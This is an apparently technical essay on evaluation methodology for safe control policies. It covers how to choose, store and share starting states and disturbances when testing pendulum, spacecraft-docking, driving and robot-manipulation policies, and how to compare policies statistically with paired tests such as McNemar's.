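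When starts have a non-zero velocity, some random draws may already break the constraint, and the program needs a way to handle them. *Testing Spacecraft Formation Flying with Crazyflie Drones as Satellite Surrogates* (2024) describes a docking policy whose starts come from a seeded random number generator, with a built-in check that keeps the initial speed under the safety limit. Such a check can discard a draw that is too fast or scale its velocity down to the limit. Suppose the deputy starts at 120 m, where the limit is 0.4465 m/s, and the program draws each velocity component uniformly between −0.4465 and 0.4465 m/s. About 48 percent of the draws exceed the limit. Discarding them leaves a uniform distribution over the allowed velocities, but scaling them down puts 48 percent of all starts exactly on the limit, with zero margin.

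None of these distributions is correct in itself. A violation rate is always an average over a distribution that somebody chose. If the test is meant to predict failures in use, the distribution should match how starts arise in use, and the test report should give its formula or code. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (Yu et al., 2026) describes the same problem in training. Reinforcement learning improves the average over a distribution that the user specifies, whereas safe control aims for the largest possible set of states from which the system stays safe. A small part of the region has little effect on that average, even if failure there is certain.

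### Corners and edges

The evaluator can make sure the test includes extreme starts by adding the corners, where every variable is at either its minimum or its maximum. With n variables there are 2 to the power n corners, which is four for the pendulum and 64 for a system with six variables.

Oestreich and colleagues used corners to choose among versions of a policy during training. Their task was the Apollo manoeuvre in which the command module turns round and docks with the lunar module. A starting state has twelve variables, three each for position, velocity, attitude and rotation rate, so the full set has 4,096 corners. They varied seven of the variables (the distance along the approach, the three velocities and the three rotation rates), which gave 128 corners. After each update, they ran the policy from all 128 and saved it if it docked from at least as many as the best version so far.

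The number of episodes required is a good reason to stop at seven variables. The policy learned from 600,000 episodes in batches of 128, which made about 4,700 updates. Seven variables give 128 corners, so testing them at every update took as many episodes as the training did. Testing all 4,096 corners would have taken 32 times as many. With only seven variables, the selection test didn't push the sideways offsets or the attitude angles to their limits.

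After thousands of rounds of selection using those 128 corners, the saved policy's score on them was no longer a fair estimate of its general performance. Oestreich and colleagues therefore ran a separate final test from 1,000 random starts, and the policy docked from every one. It had trained on a wider range of starts than the test used, so none of the 1,000 lay at the edge of its training range.

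The worst start in a box, meaning the one with the lowest margin, is sure to be a corner if the margin only rises or only falls as any one variable increases with the others held fixed. A neural network may not meet this condition, so it can fail in the middle of the box while passing at every corner. Some corners are also fairly easy. At two of the pendulum's four corners, the pendulum leans by 0.8 radians but is already moving back towards upright.

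The docking region is a shell and has no corners, so the evaluator has to work out which starting points are extreme. Six directions (ahead, behind, above, below and to either side of the orbital plane) at both 100 and 150 m give twelve points. The equations of motion treat above and below alike, but one reason to run the test is to find out whether a learned policy treats them differently, so it's worth keeping all twelve points rather than dropping half.

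Choosing points deliberately also makes sense when runs are scarce. When Arora and colleagues moved from simulation to the floating platform, they had only four runs per method, because the air tank keeps the platform afloat for a limited time. Four random starts are too few to give a useful estimate of a rate, but four starts that differ in a known way, and are the same for every policy, can at least show whether each policy handles those cases.

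### Starts from operational records

If a system or its predecessor has already been used, an evaluator can take starting states from its records, such as the states in which an earlier controller handed over to the docking controller. The evaluator then doesn't have to guess a distribution, and the variables come in realistic combinations. Drawing each variable independently might pair a high speed with a tight turn that no driver would attempt.

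Driving research does this on a large scale. The nuPlan benchmark, built on real-world driving, tests planners on scenarios sorted into types. In its simulator, the planner can drive among traffic that reacts to it or traffic that doesn't. *Sequence of Expert* (2025) adds a validation set called Train14, which has the same number and types of scenarios as the existing Val14 set but comes entirely from the training data. It reports that a random number generator picked the scenarios in one go, with no manual selection. The single draw is worth reporting because drawing several sets and keeping the one with the most favorable results would also be manual selection.

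Records from a cautious earlier policy will contain few dangerous states, and a new policy may reach situations that the old one never did. The number of recorded states can also overstate the variety of situations covered. A docking approach logged once a second for ten minutes contains 600 states, all from a single approach. Taking one starting state from each approach avoids counting the same situation hundreds of times.

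### Starts where an earlier policy failed

Engineers tend to keep the starting states from which a policy has failed. These states are useful for checking a repair, but they bias any comparison between that policy and another.

Suppose policies A and B each violate the constraint from 100 of the same 1,000 random starts, and their failures are unrelated, so both fail from ten of the starts. The two policies are equally safe. But if an engineer keeps only the 100 starts where A failed and runs both policies from them, A fails 100 times and B fails ten times, so B appears ten times safer. If the engineer had kept the starts where B failed instead, A would have appeared ten times safer.

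Partial overlap between the failures reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. If A and B each have 100 failures and share 50 of them, B still looks twice as safe. For two equally safe policies, the bias disappears only if they fail from exactly the same starts.

Randomness in the runs produces a similar illusion with a single policy. Suppose policy A fails 10 percent of the time from any start, purely by chance. An engineer who collects 100 starts that led to failure, makes a useless change to the policy and runs it again from those starts will see about ten failures and may conclude that the change fixed 90 percent of the original failures.

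The comparison stays fair if the engineer keeps every start where either A or B failed, because the discarded starts, where both passed, don't affect which policy has more failures. This set has 190 starts, with 100 failures for each policy. Both policies now fail from 53 percent of the starts, though, so the percentages no longer measure how often each policy fails overall. The engineer also can't add a third policy to the comparison. An equally safe policy C, with failures unrelated to the others, would fail from about 19 of the 190 starts and look five times safer than either.

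The bias also appears in a milder form when a benchmark keeps a planner's worst results. *VLMPlanner* (2025) tests driving planners on two sets of hard scenarios. To build them, it drew 100 random scenarios of each of 14 types, ran a planner called PDM on them and kept the 20 with the worst scores in each type, or 280 per set. PDM won the nuPlan challenge in 2023, so its failures are a sensible place to look for hard cases. But PDM scores low on these sets because they were selected that way, so a rival shouldn't get credit for beating it there. *VLMPlanner* avoids the most direct form of the problem by building its experiments on two other planners, GameFormer and PlanTF. But a planner that resembles PDM will probably share more of its failures and be at a disadvantage.

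### A separate set for each purpose

No single list of starts does all of these jobs, so an evaluator should keep three.

| Set | Where the starts come from | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Independent draws from the stated evaluation distribution | How often does the policy violate the constraint? |
| Edge | Corners, boundaries and starts close to the limit of what is recoverable | How does it cope with hard cases that random draws rarely include? |
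| Regression | Starts from which earlier policies failed | Has a known failure come back? |

The results should never be pooled into one percentage, because that percentage would depend on the mix of test points. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) describes a method for turning ordinary driving scenarios into dangerous ones, and counts a failure when the car causes a collision or leaves the drivable area. One planner failed in 8 percent of the generated scenarios and 1 percent of the originals. A pooled set with nine originals for every generated scenario would give this planner a failure rate of 1.7 percent, and the reverse mixture would give 7.3 percent.

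The failure rate on a stress set depends largely on how hard its designers made it. In the same experiments, changing one constant in the generator raised the failure rate of another planner, Flow Planner, from 13 to 42 percent on the same 64 cases in which the car ahead brakes. Such a rate can help compare planners, but it can't predict how often one will crash on the road.

An evaluator can include extra edge cases when estimating a rate if they are drawn at random with known probabilities and each result gets a correspondingly smaller weight. Hand-picked starting states and collected failures have no such probabilities, so weighting cannot correct a percentage that includes them.

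Reporting a separate score for each kind of scenario takes almost no extra work and lets readers see how a planner does on each. *AGENTS-LLM* (2025), which uses language models to create difficult traffic scenarios, reports separate average scores for a version of the PDM planner on 50 of its generated scenarios, a small collection of hand-crafted ones and the ordinary Val14 set.

Some benchmarks go further and fix the test set itself. SafeLife is a collection of puzzle levels in which an agent has to reach its goals without disturbing the moving patterns around it. According to Weights & Biases' *First runs and observations in the Safelife benchmark*, agents train on randomly generated levels, with periodic checks on five fixed validation levels, and receive their final score from ten runs on each of 100 fixed benchmark levels. Those 1,000 runs cover only 100 different levels, and repeating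 a level can't reveal a failure that occurs only on another level.

Safety-Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks, relies more on random draws. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes one task in which the robot starts in a random direction and another in which the goal moves to a new random place each time the robot reaches it. A test point for the second task has to include the whole sequence of goal positions, just as a start in Jain and Linares's docking task includes the bearing of the arrival point.

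For the pendulum, a reasonable random set is 1,000 independent draws from the starting box. The edge set could contain the four corners and the faster starts at 0.8 radians that lie outside the box, each with its mirror image. The regression set begins with the start that produced the one failure in 1,000 runs, if it was recorded.

For docking, the random set could be 1,000 starts at rest, drawn uniformly over the volume of the shell and over direction. The edge set would contain the twelve extreme positions and some deputies already approaching at close to the speed limit. Anyone who plans to tune policies against these sets should draw a second random set at the same time and leave it unused until the tuning ends.

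## Running every policy from the same points

A list of test points makes a comparison fair only if every policy starts from those points and then runs under the same conditions. In a paper, "the same initial conditions" can mean that the starting states came from the same ranges, that the simulator used the same random seed, or that every policy started from the same stored states, which is the only one of the three that guarantees identical starts.

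### Ranges, seeds and stored states

If policies share only the ranges of starting conditions, the simulator draws new starts for each policy. For example, van Wijk, Dunlap and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection Using Illumination*, trained policies to fly one spacecraft around another and inspect its surface. They tested each finished policy on 100 runs, each with a new random position, velocity and Sun angle. Suppose an evaluator compares two identical policies this way, and each violates a constraint from 10 percent of the starting region. With 100 new starts each, their measured violation rates will differ by five or more percentage points in over a quarter of such comparisons. With shared starts and no randomness in the runs, the rates would be equal.

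Using the same random seed for every policy is better, but it does not guarantee the same starting points. A seed fixes the sequence of numbers that a random number generator produces, but not what the program uses each number for. Suppose a seed gives 0.9 and then 0.5, and the pendulum's reset code, which sets up each new episode, scales each number to the range of the variable it is drawing. If the code draws the angle first, the pendulum starts still, leaning by 0.64 radians. If somebody rewrites the code to draw the angular velocity first, the same seed starts the pendulum upright, moving at 0.8 radians per second. Drawing another variable before these two, such as a random mass, also changes both.

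Two policies run with the same seed can get different starting points even if nobody changes the reset code. This happens when the whole simulation draws from one random number generator, which *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) describes as typical of modern epidemic models that simulate individual people. Suppose two docking policies choose their thrusts at random, using three random numbers per step. If policy A's first episode lasts 600 steps and policy B's lasts 500, A has used 1,800 numbers and B only 1,500. The second episode therefore begins at a different place in the sequence for each policy, as do almost all the later ones, so only the first starting point is sure to be the same.

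Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, explain the fault by imagining a vaccine with no effect added to a simulated epidemic. The program draws an extra random number to check whether the vaccine protects each recipient. Every later event then gets a different number than it would have without the vaccine, so the epidemic can take a different course.

One remedy is to use a separate generator for each source of randomness. *Contextual Chain* (2026) does this in a simulation of computers that exchange messages after a network failure. In an earlier version with a single generator, scheduling policies that allowed more exchanges drew more random numbers, so they could face different message delays and losses under the same seed. But as Buffalo and colleagues point out, extra draws from any one generator still change the numbers that later events get from it.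 They instead calculate each random number from the seed and a label for the event that needs it, so the number doesn't depend on what else the program has drawn. For a gust or thruster error in the docking task, the label could be "test point 17, step 240, radial axis".

The simplest safeguard is to generate the starts and disturbances once, save them to a file and have every policy read them from there. For 1,000 docking points with 1,000 steps each and a disturbance along each of three axes, the file holds three million numbers and takes up only about 24 megabytes. Stored values also stay the same when the reset code or random number library changes, while values regenerated from a seed may not.

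Some disturbances depend on what the policy does. For example, the error in a distance sensor might grow with distance, so two policies at different distances should get different errors. The evaluator can store a standard random number for each step and have the simulator scale it to the policy's current state. If a policy docks early, the rest of its numbers go unused, which does no harm.

Evaluators can also adapt the placebo to check the set-up. They run the same policy twice under two names, with the second copy drawing and discarding an extra random number at every step. If any safety margin differs between the two runs, the policy is sharing a generator with something that should be independent of it. Matching results are reassuring but don't prove the set-up is sound, because another policy might trigger a random draw that this one never reaches.

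### Fixing everything except the policy

The policy must not change during the test. Van Wijk and colleagues froze the network's weights before their final runs. Some policies also rescale new observations using a running average of past ones, and the evaluator needs to freeze that average too. If a policy has a memory, the evaluator should clear it before every rollout, or the result from one test point will depend on the point before it.

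The evaluator should select actions the same way the policy will in operation, either by taking the mean action or by sampling. If the policy samples, each point needs several rollouts, and the policy's random seeds must also be fixed. *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (2026), which examines how robots cope with mirrors in a scene, runs most of its policies from five layouts per task with three policy seeds each. It uses the same layouts and seeds with and without the mirrors. It records contact with a mirror panel but doesn't end the run, so the termination rule also stays the same.

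The time step alone can determine whether a policy violates a constraint. The docking policies choose a new thrust every second, while the inspection policies of van Wijk and colleagues choose one every ten seconds for a spacecraft of the same mass. Suppose a docking policy starts at rest, 150 m from the chief, and begins with full thrust along one axis. After one second the deputy is moving at 0.083 m/s, far below the speed limit of 0.51 m/s. If the simulator instead holds that action for ten seconds, with the same network and starting point, the deputy reaches 0.83 m/s and violates the constraint on its first action.

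Time limits have similar effects. The TRI LBM Team (2025), in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, tested robot policies from Toyota Research Institute in simulation and on real robots. Every policy was better at turning a mug the right way up on the real robot than in simulation. The simulator stopped each run at a fixed time, while a human operator decided when to stop the real runs. When the team cut the real runs off at the simulator's limit, their success rate was similarly low. In a safety test, a short limit can instead make a policy look safer than it is. In *GenPA* (2026), a robot had 50 seconds to move a connector from one port to another, and the limit never interrupted a trial that was still making progress.

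### The run time assurance ablation study

Hamilton and colleagues found three inconsistencies in earlier comparisons: altering the starts for the safe agents, making only the ordinary agents learn to recover from crashes, and tuning only the safe method's settings. They don't name the studies or print corrected results, so a reader can't directly check their complaint about unequal starts. In their own experiments, they try to make a fairer comparison.

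An ablation study changes or removes one component at a time to find out what it contributes. Hamilton and colleagues did this with the run time assurance (RTA) filter. They varied how the filter determines when to intervene. An explicit filter uses a formula for the safe states, while an implicit one simulates a backup controller to check whether that controller could still keep the system safe. They also varied how the filter intervenes. A simplex filter hands control to the backup controller, while an active set-invariance filter (ASIF) changes the policy's action as little as possible.

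They trained agents in five ways:

- without a filter
- without a filter, but with a penalty for violations
- with a filter
- with a filter and a penalty whenever it intervened
- with a filter whose corrected actions the agent learned from as if they were its own

Two docking tasks, four filters, five ways of training and two learning algorithms make 80 combinations. The pendulum had one filter and four ways of training, which adds eight more. Ten training seeds for each combination make 880 agents. After training, each agent was run 100 times with the filter on and 100 times with it off.

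The table gives the results for two-dimensional docking with an implicit simplex filter and the PPO algorithm. Each percentage comes from 1,000 runs, 100 for each of ten agents.

| How the agents trained | Docked, filter on | Docked, filter off | Average violating steps per run, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 73% | 27% | 144 |
| No filter, penalty for violations | 91% | 93% | 1 |
| Filter | 92% | 34% | 148 |
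| Filter, penalty for interventions | 73% | 46% | 148 |
| Filter, corrected actions | 2% | 0% | 90 |

The agents trained with the filter and no penalty had a success rate of 0.92 with the filter on and 0.34 with it off. With the filter off, their runs averaged 176 steps, and they broke a constraint in 148 of those steps. Testing them only with the filter on would measure the combined system well but the policy itself very poorly.

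Hamilton and colleagues take the fall as a sign that some agents had learned to depend on the filter, which they say only agents trained with one can do. But agents trained without one fell nearly as far, from 73 to 27 percent. Neither group was penalized for speeding during training, so a simpler explanation is that both learned to fly too fast and the filter slowed them down. The group trained without a filter but with a penalty for violations did about equally well whether or not the filter was on.

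The study also says that only some of the ten agents became dependent, and cites the larger standard deviations in the results without the filter. For success rates, this is not evidence, because each run counts as 1 or 0 and the average therefore determines the standard deviation. An average of 0.34 gives √(0.34 × 0.66) = 0.47, the reported figure, however the successes are spread among the agents. The reward also varied more without the filter, but its standard deviation combines differences between agents with differences between starts. Separate results for each agent would be needed to tell whether only some became dependent.

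The appendix contains an accidental check on how repeatable the study is. Hamilton and colleagues report results separately for each of the four filters, and each set includes a group that trained without a filter. When these groups were also tested without one, they were four repeats of the same experiment. In two-dimensional docking with PPO, their success rates were 47, 37, 27 and 20 percent.

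Random starts can't explain such a spread, since over 1,000 runs they would typically shift a success rate by only about 1.5 points. The trained agents must have differed, although the paper describes a single set of ten training seeds. The paper doesn't explain why. One possible cause is that training shared a random number generator with the test runs done along the way, which could have drawn a different number of random values for each filter. Whatever the cause, the gap between 34 percent for agents trained with the filter and 27 percent for those trained without it is weak evidence that training with the filter made a difference. The comparison between filter on and filter off is much more reliable because it uses the same ten agents for both.

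The paper says that a fair baseline needs the same initial set and terminal conditions, and it documents identical ranges for the starting states. However, it doesn't say whether the 100 starts were the same for every agent, or for the runs with and without the filter. This hardly matters for a fall from 92 to 34 percent, but it matters more in three-dimensional docking, where agents trained with the same type of filter and a penalty docked in 89 percent of runs with the filter and 92 percent without it. Slightly easier starts could account for some of that difference. Without shared starts, nobody can list the points where removing the filter turned a successful docking into a crash, either.

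In the group's later work, *Investigating the Impact of Choice on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Space Controls*, every check during training used the same ten test cases. Each finished policy then ran from 100 random cases, always with deterministic actions, but it is unclear from the description of this test whether all the policies shared those cases.

### Physical robots

An operator can't restore the starting conditions of a physical test exactly, because objects go back in only roughly the same place, the light changes during the day, and parts wear out. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) sets out a protocol that keeps these differences small and stops them from favouring one policy.

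- Write down exactly what counts as success before the first run.
- Restore each start by laying a stored picture of it over the current camera view, or by marking positions in the scene.
- Run all the policies in one session and alternate between them.
- Don't tell the evaluator which policy is running.
- Have the same people do all the evaluating, and don't use those who demonstrated the task to the robot.

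Tests need a written definition of failure because observers can judge the same run differently. Three members of the group once watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, put the cup on the table and tip it over. Two counted the run as a failure and one as a success.

Alternating between policies protects against gradual changes in test conditions. Suppose two identical policies have 20 runs each while fading daylight steadily lowers the chance of success from 80 to 40 percent. If one policy has all its runs first, it will succeed about 70 percent of the time and the other about 50 percent. If they alternate, both will succeed about 60 percent of the time. The policy's identity should also be hidden from the evaluator, so that knowing it can't influence how they set up the scene, when they stop a hopeless run or how they judge the result.

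A policy's measured success rate can depend heavily on the starts used to test it. In a shirt-folding experiment, Kress-Gazit and colleagues ran two policies five times from each of the same five starts. Policy A succeeded in 18 of its 25 runs (72 percent) and policy B in 20 (80 percent). Both policies succeeded every time from three of the starts, so the whole difference comes from the other two, where A succeeded in three runs out of ten and B in five. Policy A would have scored 100 percent if it had been tested from only two of the easy starts, and 30 percent if it had been tested from only the two hard ones.

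After the laboratory was reorganised, the group ran policy A eight more times, twice from each of four of those starts. It failed every time, though it had previously succeeded in 13 of 20 runs from the same four starts. Two of these were easy starts, from which it had succeeded in all ten earlier runs. Hard starts therefore couldn't explain the failures, so Kress-Gazit and colleagues suspected that the surroundings had changed in a way that affected the policy. They don't identify the change.

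The episode supports using fixed starts, because they revealed the change, but it also shows that fixed starts aren't enough. If the group had first tested policy B after the reorganisation, a comparison with A's earlier results would have reflected the change in the laboratory as well as the difference between the policies. All the runs should therefore take place in one session.

Several later robot studies follow the protocol closely. The TRI LBM Team, from the same institute as most of the protocol's authors, ran 1,800 blind, randomised trials on real robots, usually 50 for each policy, task and condition. In *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026), the operator ran every policy in random order from one fixed start before setting up the next start. *Being-H0.7* (2026) describes a shared server that ran all the policies and hid from the operator which one was active.

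*Mulligan* (2026) cites the fall from 13 out of 20 to 0 out of 8 as its reason for alternating between policies. It uses 50 starting points from a scrambled Sobol' sequence, none of which was used to collect training data. Every policy runs from each starting point under an anonymous label. The labels are reshuffled at every starting point because an operator could otherwise soon notice that "policy 2" was the good one. The key to the labels stays sealed until the session ends.

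A policy added after the session is over may be tested under different conditions, even from the same points. *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* (2026) compares five robot policies on 28 combinations of instruction and layout, with three runs per policy on each combination, for a total of 420. The operator restored the layouts from photographs and didn't know which policy was running. But two of the policies had most of their runs later than the other three, and conditions in the laboratory other than the positions of objects could have changed by then. Running one of the three earlier policies again alongside the later two would have shown whether anything had changed.

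*RoboArena* (2025) makes larger changes to the protocol. Evaluators at different sites request two policies from a central server without being told which ones they are. Each evaluator arranges a scene, invents a task and runs both policies from closely matched starts, then can change all of these for the next pair. This covers far more scenes than a fixed list could, and the pairwise results combine into a ranking. But it leaves no fixed test points for running a new policy later, so the results can show which policy is better, but not whether a particular failure has gone away.

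Other benchmarks are designed to let different research groups use the same starts. *RoboColosseum* (2026), a multi-site benchmark, describes earlier projects that prescribed a common robot and workspace, rebuilt scenes from reference images, or had researchers send their policies to a shared robot. *UMI-Bench 1.0* (2026) specifies each episode with a picture of the scene at reset and a structured file describing it, which is the nearest physical equivalent of a stored state.

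By contrast, *GenPA* tests policies from random starts, with the gripper up to 5 cm from its nominal position along each axis, so the comparison has the same weakness as drawing new starts in a simulator. The paper reports the ranges and gives each policy 50 trials under each of three visual conditions.

Even a careful set-up leaves some things uncontrolled. *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), which tests policies on a group of low-cost robot arms, reports several problems. Operators reset the scene wrongly in two episodes, which were excluded. Some objects wore down during the tests, and one camera was misaligned for all but one policy. Nobody measured exactly where each run began, so the results can't show whether failures cluster in one part of the workspace. Evaluators can avoid this last problem by recording the robot's actual start as well as the intended one.

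### What another group needs to repeat the test

Kress-Gazit and colleagues ask researchers to report four things: the definition of success, the number of runs under each condition, when the runs took place and in what order, and the initial conditions, including how they relate to the starts used in training. *WasserMan* (2026), a benchmark for underwater robots, goes further on the software side. Its records link each result to the saved policy, the start, the order of the runs, the random noise, the numerical precision and the version of the code. A safety test also needs the constraint and the margins, so a full report would contain the following:

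- **Starts:** a file with every test point in full, including its units and frame of reference, together with the code that generated it. For docking this means three positions and three velocities per point, plus anything else that varies, such as the bearing of the arrival point. The report should also say whether training used the same points or the same ranges.
- **Disturbances:** the stored sequences, or the exact rule that produces them.
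- **Policies:** the saved network for each training seed, the rule for choosing actions, and any random seeds the policy uses during a run.
- **Simulator:** the code and its version, the time step, the method for updating the state and the numerical precision.
- **Rules:** the constraint function, the time limit, every event that ends a run, and whether a filter was on, with its settings.
- **Physical runs:** a picture of each start, the dates and order of the runs, who judged them, whether that person knew which policy was running, and every excluded run with the reason.
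- **Results:** one row for each policy and test point, with the safety margin, the number of violating steps and how the run ended.

Files are better than a description because descriptions can contain mistakes. For example, a reader who rebuilt the docking task with the thrust units that Hamilton and colleagues print would give the deputy thrusters twelve times too strong. A working copy of the simulator would show the correct thrust.

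An exact description can also let readers work out things the paper doesn't mention. *Investigating the Impact of Choice on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Space Controls* gives the formula for its starting positions, which draws the angle above or below the orbital plane uniformly. The positions are therefore more concentrated near the two directions perpendicular to the plane, which readers couldn't have learned from the phrase "random starting positions".

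The row for each test point matters because policies with similar totals can behave differently. In a sample report by Kress-Gazit and colleagues, two policies had to put an energy bar on a tray, and each ran twice from each of ten starts. The first succeeded 13 times and the second 14. When the first failed, it usually didn't grasp the bar or dropped it too soon. The second picked the bar up in all 20 runs, but in six of them it moved away from the tray or put the bar somewhere else. The two policies also failed from mostly different starts. For safety, such differences could matter more than the totals, since dropping an object and carrying it to the wrong place can endanger different things.

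Another group can use the same rows to check its copy of the test by running one of the published policies from a few of the stored points and comparing the margins. Small differences are normal because computers don't all round numbers the same way, and a margin very close to zero may change sign. If a margin of 0.2 m/s comes out as 0.05 m/s, something in the set-up differs, and the group should find it before testing any policy of its own.

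## Reading the results: differences between policies and runs without a violation

People usually want to conclude from a finished table of safety margins either that one policy is safer than another or that a policy is safe because it had no violations. Both conclusions need some arithmetic before anyone relies on them.

### Why shared points sharpen a comparison

Write m_A and m_B for the margins of policies A and B. The variance of their difference is

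Var(m_A − m_B) = Var(m_A) + Var(m_B) − 2 Cov(m_A, m_B)

The first two terms measure how much each policy's margin varies from start to start. The covariance is positive if the starts that give A a low margin also tend to give B a low one. If the policies run from separate random starts, the covariance is zero and the full sum of the first two terms remains.

Suppose the margins of two docking policies each have a standard deviation of 0.10 m/s across the starts, with a correlation of 0.9 when both policies run from the same starts. If each policy runs from its own 100 starts, the variance of the difference is 0.02, and the average difference has a standard error (its typical random error) of 0.014 m/s. A true difference of 0.02 m/s is then about 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance. If both policies share the same 100 starts, the variance falls to 0.002 and the standard error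 to 0.0045 m/s, so the same difference is about 4.5 standard errors. Matching that precision with separate starts would take 1,000 runs per policy.

Shared starts make the average difference between two policies less noisy only when the covariance of their results is positive. *DC-Ada* (2026), which adapts the sensor processing of robot teams by trying small changes and keeping the ones that help, argues that the covariance is usually positive when one policy is a slightly altered copy of the other. But if one pendulum policy struggles when the pendulum leans left and the other when it leans right, the covariance is negative and shared starts make the average difference noisier. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) also finds that pairing reduced the variance in a simulated economy only if the paired outcomes rose and fell together. Shared points still show where each policy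 fails, even when they don't reduce the variance.

Comparing alternatives under the same random numbers is an old simulation technique. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026), which applies it to training language-model agents, traces it to a 1953 paper by Kahn and Marshall and shows by counterexample that it does not always reduce variance. Ng and Jordan's *PEGASUS* (2000) uses the technique to search for good policies. It treats all the random numbers a simulation will need as part of the initial state, and calls this extended state a scenario. The policy and the scenario together determine everything that happens in the run. The method draws a set of scenarios once, runs every candidate policy from all of them and looks for the policy with the highest average reward. A test point stored with its own sequence of disturbances is such a scenario.

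One experiment used only 30 scenarios to train policies to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal a kilometre away. Ten training runs each produced a policy, which was tested on 50 rides. The longest of the 500 rides covered about 1.07 km, whereas earlier work on the same simulator had reported about 7 km.

Ng and Jordan also proved when such scores are reliable for every candidate policy at once. With two possible actions, the number of scenarios needed grows with the complexity of the set of candidate policies but doesn't depend on the number of states. With infinitely many actions, the guarantee can fail. In their counterexample, every policy has an even chance of scoring +1 or −1, so its true average is zero. The policies differ in which random numbers lead to which result, and there are so many policies that, for any finite list of scenarios, at least one scores +1 on all of them. Scores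 on shared scenarios can therefore overstate the performance of a policy selected from many checkpoints because of those scores.

### Twelve violations against four

Suppose policies A and B run from the same 100 points, drawn at random. A violates the constraint at 12 points and B at four. Both violate it at four points, only A does at eight, only B does at none, and neither does at 88.

McNemar's exact test ignores the 92 points where the verdicts agree, since they don't favour either policy. If A and B are equally safe, each of the other points is as likely to count against A as against B, like the toss of a coin. With w disagreements in favour of one policy, l in favour of the other and n = w + l,

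p = min(1, 2 × Σ C(n, j) / 2ⁿ), summed over j from 0 to the smaller of w and l

The p-value is the probability that two equally safe policies would produce a split at least this lopsided. Here n is 8 and the smaller count is zero, so p = 2/256, or about 0.008.

If the policies had run from separate starts, the evaluator would know only that A had violations in 12 of its 100 runs and B in four of its 100. Fisher's exact test suits that case. It takes the total of 16 runs with violations as given and calculates the probability that randomly dividing the 200 runs into two equal groups would put at least 12 of those 16 in the same group. That probability is about 0.065, which is above the customary significance threshold of 0.05.

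The p-value is 0.065 for the unpaired test and 0.008 for the paired one because only the paired test rules out the possibility that A drew harder starts. If a violation scores 1 and a clean run scores 0, the variances are 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.106 for A and 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.038 for B, and the covariance is 0.04 − 0.12 × 0.04 = 0.035. Pairing lowers the variance of the difference from 0.144 to 0.074, so separate starts would need almost twice as many runs for the same precision.

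This benefit depends on the overlap between the two sets of violations, even if the totals stay at 12 and four:

| Both violate | Only A violates | Only B violates | McNemar p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 0 | 0.008 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 0.021 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 0.039 |
| 1 | 11 | 3 | 0.057 |
| 0 | 12 | 4 | 0.077 |

A reader who has only the totals can't tell which row applies, so a report should give the number of disagreements in each direction. *NeutronGym* (2026), a set of tasks in which language models design neutron instruments, reports these counts so that readers can see how few episodes a difference may depend on. *CauSyncVLA* (2026), which tests a robot controller on 500 starts, also reports them. After one change to the training, the controller succeeded from 54 starts where the older version had failed, and failed from 18 where the older version had succeeded, a gain of 7.2 percentage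 points (p ≈ 0.00003). For another change, the corresponding counts were 24 and 17, a gain of 1.4 points that chance would easily explain (p = 0.35).

Some papers replace the exact calculation with a chi-square approximation when there are many disagreements. *When One Step Is Enough* (2026), which compares fast and slow versions of robot policies from the same physical starts, switches to the approximation at 25 disagreements. Below that number, the exact test is the better choice and takes no noticeable time to compute. For the eight disagreements above, the approximation would give a p-value of 0.013 instead of 0.008.

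The exact test can't detect a difference at the 5 percent level between policies that disagree at fewer than six points, however many points both were tested on. Five disagreements in the same direction give p = 0.06, and six give p = 0.03. For two pendulum policies, one with a single violation and the other with none, p is 1.

### Fourteen policies on 8,000 cases

*LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses paired runs on a much larger scale. It tests fourteen pretrained robot policies on the same 8,000 simulated cases, in which a robot arm has to complete a task such as moving an object to a target. Each policy runs each case twice from the same initial state and random seed. In the second run, the simulator replays the first run's actions up to a certain moment and then makes a change, such as moving the target or shifting the camera. The study measures task success, not compliance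 with a safety constraint, but the analysis would be the same.

Their McNemar tests compare each policy's disturbed runs with its own undisturbed ones. One policy, MolmoAct2, succeeded in both runs of 5,091 cases and failed in both runs of 1,309. It succeeded only without the disturbance in 1,336 cases and only with it in 264, so its success rate fell from 80.3 to 66.9 percent. The success rates of all fourteen policies fell, by between 11.0 and 25.7 percentage points, and with this many cases none of the drops could plausibly be due to chance.

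The four counts also show that the fall in success rate can be a misleading measure of robustness. SmolVLA had the smallest fall, 11.0 points, but it succeeded in only 26.1 percent of the undisturbed runs, and the change turned 56.1 percent of those successes into failures, the largest share of any policy. MolmoAct2 lost the smallest share of its successes, 20.8 percent.

The success rate can also stay almost the same when many individual outcomes change. In a separate experiment with 1,000 camera shifts, the policy HiMem-WAM succeeded in 72.5 percent of undisturbed runs and 72.6 percent of disturbed ones. With the camera shifted, 66 cases that had succeeded failed, and 67 that had failed succeeded. McNemar's test gives p = 1, correctly indicating no evidence of a change in the success rate, but an engineer trying to find out why the robot fails would want to look at all 133 changed cases.

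Zhang, Jin and colleagues compare policies in pairs, matching the runs case by case, and apply Holm's correction. Fourteen policies make 91 pairs, so if all the policies were equally good, testing each pair at the 5 percent level would produce four or five false differences on average. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/91, the next smallest with 0.05/90 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. This keeps the chance of even one false difference below 5 percent.

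Even 8,000 cases are not always enough to tell two policies apart. In the disturbed runs, MolmoAct2 succeeded 5,355 times and the runner-up, π0.5, 5,259 times. The difference of 96 would be significant in an uncorrected McNemar test only if there were fewer than about 2,400 cases where one policy succeeded and the other failed. If their successes were unrelated, there would be nearly 3,600 such cases.

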